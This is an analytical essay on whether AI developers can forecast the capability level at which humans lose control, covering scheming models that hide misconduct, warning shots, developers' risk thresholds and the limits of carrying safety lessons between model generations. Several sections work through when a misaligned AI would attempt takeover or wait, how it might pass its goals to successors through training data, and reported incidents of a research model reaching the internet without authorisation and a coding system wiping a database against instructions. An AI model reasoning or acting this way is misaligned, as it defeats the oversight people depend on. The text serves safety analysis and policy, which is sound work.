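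Suppose X is at level 3 and Y is at level 8. The developer sees some misconduct at levels 1 and 2, introduces a new safety method, and sees none at levels 3 to 7. She would see this if the method worked, but also if it did nothing and the models became good enough at hiding their misconduct. If she started out thinking the two explanations equally likely, she should still think so after five generations with no visible misconduct. The threshold T is Y in this case, and she has no evidence of where it is, because neither the earlier misconduct nor its disappearance depended on it.

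Studying models just below X doesn't solve the problem. Those models are hard to catch, so researchers will miss many of them, and they may not be able to tell whether a technique has stopped a model from scheming or made it slightly better at hiding it. Models that are bad at hiding may also differ in important ways from models that are good at it. Greenblatt suggests that researchers could deliberately create schemers whose goals are not allied, which would have more reason to take risks or accept deals.

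He calls the example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He agrees with Barak that people will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but mostly doubts that they will do it well. Capable models are expensive, so researchers may have few distinct schemers to examine, and AI that speeds up its own development may leave them little time. Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but expects useful insights from current and upcoming models, even if the insight is that the problem is getting worse.

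One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming was more pessimistic. He expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models become more aware of their situation and receive more safety training, and warned that this "will seem like progress". Companies also have commercial reasons to train away visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. So Barak's trend in visible failures could reverse even if the danger were still growing.

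Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous, but thinks it will be fast. He would agree that people had several chances to learn if he expected AIs to repeatedly take over their company's data centre, or talk its leaders into trusting them, and then get caught before any AI could win, but he doesn't expect this. He asked which failures Barak foresaw that would closely resemble the first unrecoverable one, and Barak mainly answered that successive models from several companies would differ only a little.

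### Whether a weak AI would try early

A failed takeover attempt by an AI with poor odds would be a **warning shot**, the field's term for a failure short of catastrophe that reveals the danger. Such attempts will come first only if the AI is willing to try despite poor odds.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, shows how much depends on that willingness. An AI that cares only about the expected amount of resources, and has a 50 per cent chance of winning control of the universe, would turn down any guaranteed offer of less than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse instead, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In their main example, the value that the AI places on having w dollars is

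$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$$

This value cannot exceed 1, even for an AI that owns everything, and a stream of wages worth 800 dollars already brings it to 0.9997. Thornley explains in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* that an AI sure of its wages would therefore rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97 per cent. A population of such AIs could remain far above T for years without causing trouble. That would be very good, but it would not be evidence about T.

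A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this would just remove the warning shots. The reply was that an AI paid to show compelling evidence of its own misalignment would have a similar effect to a warning shot, without the damage. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, similarly proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves. Those too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over may have no better option than to accept.

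An AI also has to compare trying now with leaving the attempt to a successor. Let p be its chance of success now, P the chance that a later model would have, and s the share of its aims that the later model's victory would achieve. If failure brings it nothing and it is neutral about risk, it should try now only when

$$p > s \times P$$

With p at 10 per cent and P at 95 per cent, the AI tries now if s is below about 10.5 per cent and otherwise waits. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that waiting is dangerous for an AI with unusual goals, because developers are still training it and may change or replace it before it gets another chance. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* adds that the danger depends on the goal. An AI that wants to seize all the energy in the universe to answer more questions can guess that the next model from the same training process will want this too,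 but an AI that wants every chimpanzee to have six fingers on one hand and four on the other can't guess that its successor will share its goal.

An AI might also be able to raise s itself. A commenter under Barak's post suggests that a model asked to write training data for its successors could use the data to pass on its goals. That possibility gives a model a reason not to make an early attempt, and the reason gets stronger as developers rely more on AI to build AI. Frequent retraining has the opposite effect, because a model that expects its goals to be replaced has little reason to wait. I don't think anyone can say which effect will be larger, and different models may well face different choices.

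People then have to notice the failed attempt before another one succeeds. Suppose that AIs keep making attempts, each with probability p of success, and that people notice each failure with probability d. The chance that they notice a failure before any attempt succeeds is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,d}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

| Chance of success at which AIs are willing to try (per cent) | Chance of a noticed failure first, if people notice 90 per cent of failures | If people notice 20 per cent of failures |
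|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 95 |
| 10 | 89 | 64 |
| 50 | 47 | 17 |
| 95 | 5 | 1 |

Good monitoring helps a lot in the middle of the table but very little at the bottom, where AIs hold back until they are nearly sure to win. The model doesn't account for how AIs may respond to the monitoring. If they know people are likely to catch a failed attempt, careful AIs will wait for better odds, so improving d can move the situation down a row in the table.

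The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes using a method that intelligence agencies rely on to detect and track approaching threats. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026) about the report, the interviewer describes it as a roadmap for tracking warning shots and telling policymakers about them before the point of no return. This should help people notice warning shots, but not work out how much time is left before that point.

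### What a failed attempt would reveal

If an AI tried to take control and failed but had a real chance of succeeding, then loss of control was already possible. That AI's capability level is an upper bound on T under the conditions it faced. Weaker models could also have been above T without making an attempt. An attempt with no real chance of success sets no bound and shows only that the AI was willing to try.

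These cases would be hard to tell apart, and early attempts to take control are likely to be misleading, because the first AIs to try will tend to be the ones that most overrate their chances. A clumsy failure by one of them could persuade people that T is far away, when in fact more capable and better-informed models had decided to wait.

A commenter in the discussion of Barak's post gave an example of how developers might deliberately provoke an early attempt. In the example, an AI's estimate of its chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once the estimate reaches 23 per cent. Its developers trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, so it tries on day 18, when its true chance is 18 per cent. If they contain it, they can study it. But they would probably have to repeat the experiment to learn much, and over five independent attempts the chance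 that at least one succeeds would be about 63 per cent. If the AI's cut-off were 99 per cent instead of 23, the same trick would lead it to try when its true chance was 94 per cent. Nobody knows the cut-off, whether AIs decide in this way, or how to measure what an AI believes about its chances.

Thornley draws a similar lesson about unprovoked attempts. On illustrative numbers, a risk-neutral AI would try only if its chance of success were above 1 per cent, which he calls a fairly big risk to take. Convincing evidence would probably come only from an attempt that got quite far, and such attempts are more likely than average to succeed. He also expects most failed attempts to look ambiguous. The AI might offer a justification, people might blame one company's carelessness, and the news might never get out of the laboratory. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people would take a failed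 takeover much more seriously than complicated evidence from an AI that had accepted a deal. Thornley replied that everyone with access to a risk-averse AI could check for themselves by giving it money to donate to a charity and seeing whether it kept the money. That test would be easier to repeat than a takeover attempt, but it would show only that the AI was misaligned and would not help locate T.

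Learning from a failure also requires understanding it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers concluded that it had probably started in damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and that the pure-oxygen atmosphere and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers, Yudkowsky and Soares write, instead respond to unwanted behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. They also expect any clear disaster to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. If a terrorist used such an AI to make a bioweapon, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Such a disaster would cause terrible harm, and developers would learn almost nothing about T from it.

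Even a clear warning shot may fail to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who would all suffer the same disaster whichever of them caused it. Because the disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, the harm cancels out when each compares leading with following. Learning that the disaster would be worse than expected therefore changes neither one's choice. A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's may even speed up. The paper recommends rules that change these incentives, such as legal liability.

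That result concerns a warning about how bad a disaster would be, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, cooperation broke down because players were unsure where the danger began. A failed takeover attempt would do more to slow a race if it convinced rival developers that their next models would also be above T. To believe that, they would have to accept that the AI had come close to succeeding, and that it would have done so even without one company's unusually poor security.

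## How developers and governments pair forecasts with thresholds

Developers can work out what to worry about without waiting for a failed takeover. They forecast what their next models will be able to do, decide in advance which abilities would require them to act, and test for those abilities as models improve. Their forecasts are much less accurate than the perfect ones imagined so far, though how much less depends on what they are predicting.

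### From training runs to useful work

The easiest thing to forecast is how well a model will predict text. During training, developers measure a model's average error at guessing the next fragment of a text. As they spend more computing power C, the error falls roughly along the curve

$$\text{error}(C)=e_0+a\,C^{-b}$$

Here e₀ is the error that would remain after unlimited training, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Developers find the constants by fitting the curve to small runs. Suppose e₀ is 1.7, a is 1 and b is 0.1. Runs that use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power then have errors of 2.70, 2.49 and 2.33, and a developer can extend the curve to predict an error of about 2.10 for a run that uses 10,000 units. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

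A drop from 2.33 to 2.10 doesn't show whether the model will find a flaw in a bank's software, because the average covers all kinds of text and very little of it relates to hacking. Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it finishes about 90 per cent of the time. A forecaster who expected 99 per cent when the true figure was 99.9 would be wrong by less than one percentage point on each step but by more than 50 points on the whole task.

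### The trend in task length

Many forecasters therefore ignore the training curve and extrapolate from what finished models have done, especially from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, somewhat faster than the 131 days (about 4.3 months) that METR estimated in January.

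Some forecasts based on this trend can now be checked. In mid-January 2026, when the best model managed about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of exceeding roughly 40. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had already measured a model at about 12 hours, and her forecast felt much too conservative. If a working week is 40 hours, the November figure is close to the upper end of her range. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but at the present pace the horizon grows from 24 hours to 40 in less than three months, which is a fairly small error for a forecast made nearly a year ahead.

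Any one model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. METR's 12-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours because its tests contained few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

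Cheating is another source of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tried to measure its horizon in June. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

Converting the errors into time makes them easier to compare.

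| Source of error | Size as a ratio | Equivalent delay at one doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in human times, in one direction | 2.3 | 4 months |
| Uncertainty about the 12-hour model, from end to end | 12 | 13 months |
| Different ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | at least 24 | at least 16 months |
| Extrapolated horizon compared with real work inside OpenAI and Google | 33 to 41 | 18 to 19 months |

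The last row comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used the two companies' data on tasks their own staff give to AI to estimate how long a task can be if the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time. Faisal reports his estimates as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from the AI Futures Project, overestimated those horizons by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found the gap widening, so a delay of 18 or 19 months may understate the forecasts' error. His figures don't contradict METR's, which come from cleaner tasks and a 50 per cent success rate, but they make it hard to say which horizon a developer should care about.

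Each doubling of an AI's time horizon can require a different gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Every step in the ten-level example had a definite size, but a real forecaster can predict two more doublings without knowing how large a gain in capability they represent.

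If researchers removed all these errors, a developer might know that her next model will handle an 80-hour task, but she still could not tell whether 80 hours is too many.

Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers to use, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models are improving at this task, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above its bar, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. A forecaster who looked only at task length might expect AI to replace researchers soon, while one who looked only at test design might expect people to remain essential for years. Neither forecaster has shown which kind of judgement an AI would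 need to escape human control.

### The thresholds developers write down

Developers use thresholds that they can describe and at least try to test, in place of the unknown point where loss of control begins. Many of the thresholds relevant to control concern AI research, because an AI that could do researchers' work might speed up the development of much stronger successors. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) quotes the versions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used that year. OpenAI set its own in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*.

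| Developer and threshold, 2025 wording | What reaches it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | A model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Machine Learning R&D acceleration level 1 | A model whose use has left AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | A model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
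| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | A model that can carry out AI research by itself, or that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The same model can meet one of these definitions and not another. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A doubling would probably count as substantial acceleration under Google DeepMind's wording. But Anthropic could still need its junior researchers, and a doubling is far below the tenfold speed-up that METR treated as a precursor to a takeover. Google DeepMind's threshold is also written in the past tense, so a developer can forecast that a model will reach it but can confirm this only after people have used the model and progress has sped up.

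When a model reaches a threshold, the company must add protection, which may or may not mean stopping. OpenAI does not release a model at its High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. This matters for loss of control because a dangerous model might do harm before it is released. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. So even after a model has been classified, people must still judge how much protection is enough. OpenAI was still using these levels in November 2026, when it placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the High tier for self-improvement, according to a headline EconoTimes carried alongside *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

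The companies seldom explain how they chose their thresholds. Holden Karnofsky made this point about the early policies in 2024, but added that waiting for thorough research could have delayed them for years. The companies also give no argument linking their proxies to T. Stix and colleagues note that the companies do not frame these thresholds in terms of loss of control. Google DeepMind came closest in 2025, with a level defined by a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to evade basic oversight. A model reaches that level when the company can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Because the level depends on the company's confidence, it could be well below T if staff are cautious or above T if they have overlooked something.

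Even a clearly written threshold can be hard to apply. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and did not think the evidence adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR criticised its small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the other evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

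METR also objected that the argument overlooked that research could speed up substantially before full automation. Suppose an AI instantly does nine tenths of a researcher's work and can't do the rest. It hasn't fully automated her job, but she now finishes in a day what used to take ten. A company watching for full automation could correctly forecast that the next model will fall short of it and still miss the tenfold speed-up.

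### Legal thresholds

Governments have also set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has capabilities that pose a systemic risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers know before training begins whether they will cross these thresholds, because they decide how much computing power to use. The thresholds are useful for deciding which companies have to do safety work, but people can make a model more dangerous without using more computing power in training, by improving its tools or giving it wider access.

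Legal definitions of loss of control are harder to apply. The EU's code of practice defines it as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this covers incidents that have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. They think the code's drafters must have meant something more serious, since the code applies to risks with a significant effect on the European market. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is similarly broad. It would have the Department of Energy assess the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, which include an AI operating beyond the scope its developers intended.

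If a loss-of-control threshold includes incidents like the wiped database, models have already crossed it, and forecasting that the next model will cross it too doesn't help. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids this problem by defining loss of control as having no clear path to regaining control, but the capability level T at which that begins is unknown.

A company can use more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including Europe's, and keeps its *Preparedness Framework* for its own practices. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal limits on computing power. The same forecast could therefore put a model above a threshold in one framework and below the corresponding threshold in the other.

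Stix and colleagues propose measuring the severity of loss of control in money. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had outcomes concrete enough to price. For the lower boundary, they borrowed the $1 billion threshold (about $1.4 billion after inflation) that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counts as a national event. The least severe of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, well above that threshold. A monetary threshold makes it easier to agree on whether an event was serious enough to count, but a developer could use it beforehand only with a forecast of the damage.

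### Tripwires and acceptable risk

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) calls such thresholds tripwires. They are abilities chosen in advance, and a developer whose model showed one would need to have certain protections in place. If the protections weren't ready, the developer would have to delay releasing the model or even building it. By then, three leading companies had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen had said they would.

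Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to correspond to a plausible way of causing great harm and to require protections that take a long time to prepare, since companies can adopt quick and cheap ones right away. Forecasts should help most with the slow protections. If a company needs two years to secure a model against theft by a foreign government, it has to start two years before it has a model worth stealing.

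Karnofsky also proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For example, to find out whether an AI could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, testers might see whether it could guide one through a harmless task of equal difficulty. A model that fails is probably below the tripwire. If a model passes, it might still be harmless in practice, but testers would have no harder test to show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the danger could well be real. He expected the easier tests of 2024 to stop giving either reassurance or clear signs of danger as models improved, and METR's tasks reached that point within two years.

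He suggested six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking, one for persuasion and one for automating AI research. None was the ability to take control from people. He mostly considered abilities that at least some human experts have, and no human expert has ever disempowered everyone else. His sketch treats misaligned AI mainly as something to protect against. He wrote that developers might need a strong plan for preventing or detecting an AI's attempts to seek power, but he did not know how or when they could do this reliably.

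A tripwire is a capability threshold, while a risk threshold is the most danger someone is willing to accept, such as a 1 per cent chance of losing control. Karnofsky used a rough risk threshold to choose his tripwires, looking for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of doing more than $100 billion of damage or a "substantial" likelihood of doing more than $10 billion. He gave no percentages. If the words mean 1 per cent and 10 per cent respectively, both come to an expected loss of at least $1 billion, but readers could easily choose percentages ten times higher or lower.

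People can state a risk threshold without knowing where T is, but to apply it to a model they have to convert it into a level of capability, which requires an estimate of T. Suppose two developers both refuse any step with more than a 5 per cent chance of crossing T. One thinks T is equally likely to be at any of the next ten capability levels, so even a one-level step carries a 10 per cent risk and she can't take it. The other thinks T is equally likely to be at any of the next hundred, so he can take a step of up to five levels under the same policy.

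### Limiting access when nobody knows the threshold

Stix and colleagues expect the critical level of each ability to be hard to forecast, partly because researchers have not established exactly how the abilities would lead to harm. They therefore set aside capability thresholds for now.

Thresholds are also harder to set because the dangerous level of one ability could depend on the levels of others. By Stix and colleagues' count, the *International AI Safety Report* names about ten relevant abilities, which form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. They found no consensus on how to account for these combinations. Testing them all would be a huge job, even for a developer who could predict each ability perfectly.

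They recommend acting on things people can control directly, such as the deployment context, meaning what somebody uses an AI for and where. A military AI that only transcribes archive documents carries much less risk than one that helps choose targets. They class critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings, where a fault could spread before anyone had time to respond. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

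In other cases they would give an AI only the access and permissions its task requires, which computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege. They can apply it without knowing T, because an assistant that summarises letters doesn't need to open accounts with cloud providers, however close T is.

Such restrictions can make a forecast useful. In the ten-level example, suppose L is 100 and strict limits on access raise T by two levels, wherever it was. T is then equally likely to be at any level from 3 to 12, so a one-level step can't cross it, but a four-level step has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. Without a forecast the developer pauses, but with one she can build whenever the step is small, which is worth 0.5 to her on average. The same forecast was worth nothing without the limits. She still doesn't know where T is, and the forecast helps only if she is right that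 the limits raise it by at least one level.

The limits also reduce the model's benefit. If they remove a fifth of it, the forecast is worth 0.4 instead of 0.5. Stix and colleagues expect this loss to grow as AI becomes more capable, because companies and governments will have more to gain from giving it broad access. They think society will probably end up in a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, everything they need to cause loss of control if they malfunction or turn out to have the wrong goals. By then, people would have to rely on safeguards holding indefinitely. Restricting access is therefore a sensible policy for now, but Stix and colleagues offer no way to tell how long it will be enough.

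### Hacking ability and a research model's escape

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This decision depended on Anthropic recognising the danger.

Anthropic could act before general release without an accurate forecast because people know roughly what dangerous hacking looks like and can test a finished model for it. The Mythos case resembles the ten-level example, in which someone who knew T but had no forecast did much better than someone who had a perfect forecast but did not know T. A good forecast would have helped mainly by giving software companies more time to make repairs.

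OpenAI has paired a forecast with a threshold for cybersecurity risk. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that the company was preparing as if new models could reach that level. It was training them to respond safely to harmful requests and strengthening them for defensive security work. The forecast didn't have to be exact, since the company had already described what it was preparing for. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold specified what evidence staff should look for and required stronger safeguards once they found it.

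Mythos and Astra are good evidence for the value of a recognisable threshold, but only for dangers that developers can study safely in a finished model. Anthropic could build Mythos and then decide who should have it. If a model can take control from its developer, testing it once it is finished may be too late.

EconoTimes, summarising OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited, unauthorised access to the internet. No forecast that a model would cross a threshold had prompted the pause.

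A perfect forecast of the model's abilities might not have prevented the incident, because the model got out through a weakness in OpenAI's systems. Somebody would also have had to know about the weakness and ask what the model would do with it. An outcome forecast would have covered both the weakness and the model's use of it, but a developer who knew about the weakness could have repaired it.

The twelve-day pause ended after OpenAI had investigated and closed the gap. OpenAI could then say whether the same thing could happen again in the same way, but it had no threshold for judging how close the model was to being able to escape for good. Without one, nobody could say whether twelve days was long enough for anything beyond the repair.

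In an earlier and less clear-cut decision, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek reported the August pause in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the July incident, in which its agents had affected another company's systems, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. A threshold and an incident can therefore reinforce each other. But this threshold was for hacking, and the failure of control again became visible only when it happened.

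OpenAI has since changed how it looks for such failures. According to EconoTimes, it now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out, so that it can find weaknesses before another model does. If a research model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. OpenAI doesn't claim that its barriers are impossible to breach. These tests measure how well the barriers hold against its current models, but the company needs a capability forecast to estimate how well they will hold against the next one. That forecast would be valuable even though nobody knows where loss of control begins, because OpenAI could strengthen the barriers before training the model.

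In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published while the September pause was still in force, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that the complexity of new AI capabilities makes such rigour difficult. That month OpenAI also promised to work for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Because the proposed rule covers every frontier run, it can take effect before anyone knows T, but reviewers will still need some idea of where T lies to decide whether a run may continue.

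## Which kinds of optimism depend on forecasting

The reviewers in OpenAI's proposal would have to foresee danger and stop the run in time. Some people are optimistic about AI because they expect this to work. Others could stay optimistic even if forecasting were impossible. They may expect that safety lessons will carry over from one model to the next, that work with weaker models will make stronger ones less dangerous, or that society will become too well defended for any single AI to take over. Most optimists combine several of these hopes, so an argument against one may barely change their minds.

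### Seeing the danger in time

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan (2025) debate whether people will get a clear warning. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects one before it is too late. He thinks that if none comes, the most likely reason will be that people did not measure the right things.

Cotra tested this view with a hypothetical controlled trial which found that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have shown AI getting close to this ability, and that governments would then have worked on other obstacles to an attack, such as screening orders for the materials. But if the first trial came as a surprise, and a pause would keep the ability from attackers, he thought some version of a pause might be justified.

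Forecasts would be very useful here, because everyone can agree on which result would be too dangerous. If a forecast showed that next year's model would pass the trial, governments would have a year to tighten the screening. Loss of control has no such trial, and the nearest thing Cotra could suggest was to watch how AI companies use their own systems, for instance whether AIs reach the level of team leaders, handle procurement or move large sums of money. Narayanan said seeing this would substantially change his views. But a company could correctly forecast that AI will make 30 per cent of its procurement decisions next year and 60 per cent the year after, and still not know whether either share is too high.

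Anyone who hopes to see the danger and stop needs both a forecast and at least a lower bound on T, the loss-of-control threshold. With a bound, people could keep building below it and stop when they forecast that the next model would pass it. Without one, Narayanan's approach comes close to building until somebody shows that the next model is dangerous. In the ten-level example, a developer who always builds loses 24 on average when the loss is 100.

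Narayanan thinks progress will be continuous by default, and researchers can help make it so by structuring their work properly. He adds that without continuity, the argument for costly precautions has the same structure as an argument for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow. The comparison is a fair challenge to people who want such precautions, but it isn't evidence that a warning will come.

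People would also have to agree to stop. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about learning from experiments, but he expects no strong consensus about catastrophically risky systems until they already pose a serious risk every year. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs that are not blatant enough to make most of them change course. Developers with the same perfect forecast could still disagree about whether it was a reason to stop, unless they had settled beforehand what would count as one.

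### Carrying lessons from model to model

Barak, Shlegeris and Collier rely more on the similarity between one model and the next. If the first model that could take control closely resembles its predecessors, the methods that kept those safe will probably work on it too, and nobody needs to know in advance which model it will be. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that alignment techniques only have to carry over from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to GPT-5.5, rather than all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4.

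In the comments under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak says he does not believe that an alignment technique will work one day and completely fail after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, as in the book's fictional scenario. He admits that superintelligence might need a completely different approach from today's. In that case, he argues, superintelligence is probably further off, and developing the present kind of model is less risky.

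Buck Shlegeris makes a related complaint in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he thinks that by the time anyone can build one, the world will probably have had powerful AI for a while, and researchers will be more used to models whose unintended actions have bad consequences. He says *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* barely explains why these differences wouldn't matter.

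The ten-level example can show why this hope doesn't require knowing T. Suppose a safety method has a 2 per cent chance of failing for each level that a model rises, so 8 per cent for a four-level step. Below T, developers notice the failure and repair it. At T or above, the failure causes a loss of 100. A one-level step has a 10 per cent chance of crossing T, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2, and building has an expected payoff of 0.8. A four-level step has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.08 × 100 = 3.2 and a payoff of −2.2. If a developer doesn't know which step is coming, her expected payoff from building is −0.7, so she pauses. With a perfect forecast, she builds only when the step is small, and her overall expected payoff is 0.4.

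She knows no more about T than before, but the forecast helps her by showing when a step is too large for the old lessons to be reliable. So people with this kind of optimism don't depend on forecasts, but they have a good use for them. This conclusion depends on the 2 per cent figure, though. If the loss were a million times the benefit, the developer should build only if the chance of failure on a one-level step were below one in 100,000.

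The danger would also continue after the first safe crossing, because nobody could repair a failure in any later model either. A commenter under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* adds that if AIs take over building their successors, every generation from then on has to pass on its good intentions without a mistake.

### How much has to carry over

Developers could try to estimate the 2 per cent from past generations, and the record so far is mixed. Collier notes that hostility like that of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that produced jealous, angry messages after failing to break up a journalist's marriage, is now extremely rare. But she agrees that nobody should expect methods that worked on a small model from 2023 to work on much more capable and autonomous ones.

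A commenter replying to her under *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a less encouraging case from the book. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Another commenter, under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, says OpenAI's o3 had a reputation for lying and that later models improved. He considers such failures tolerable at this stage, but they make him doubt that developers are handling the changes between model generations as well as the hopeful argument requires.

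If methods had carried over in every one of twenty generations, people could reasonably expect them to carry over to the next ordinary one, but a model that crosses T also has an option that none of its predecessors had. One of Barak's commenters argues that anyone who wants humanity to gamble on building superintelligence must show that the methods that dealt with earlier problems will very likely work on a model that tries to take over once it is smart enough. Barak answers that there is no single decisive test for which everything else is practice, because companies already use models for real work and keep widening what they do. That makes a sudden change in circumstances less likely, but the model would still have the new option.

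Harms agrees with Collier that a long, slow period with weaker AI would probably help, comparing it to a computer game in which players build up their skills on weak enemies before meeting a powerful one. But he denies that such a period would give people more than one attempt when powerful AI arrives. If astronomers detected an asteroid on course for Earth too late for a second mission, everything engineers had learned from earlier spacecraft would be relevant, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it. Harms reads Yudkowsky as thinking that current safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant.

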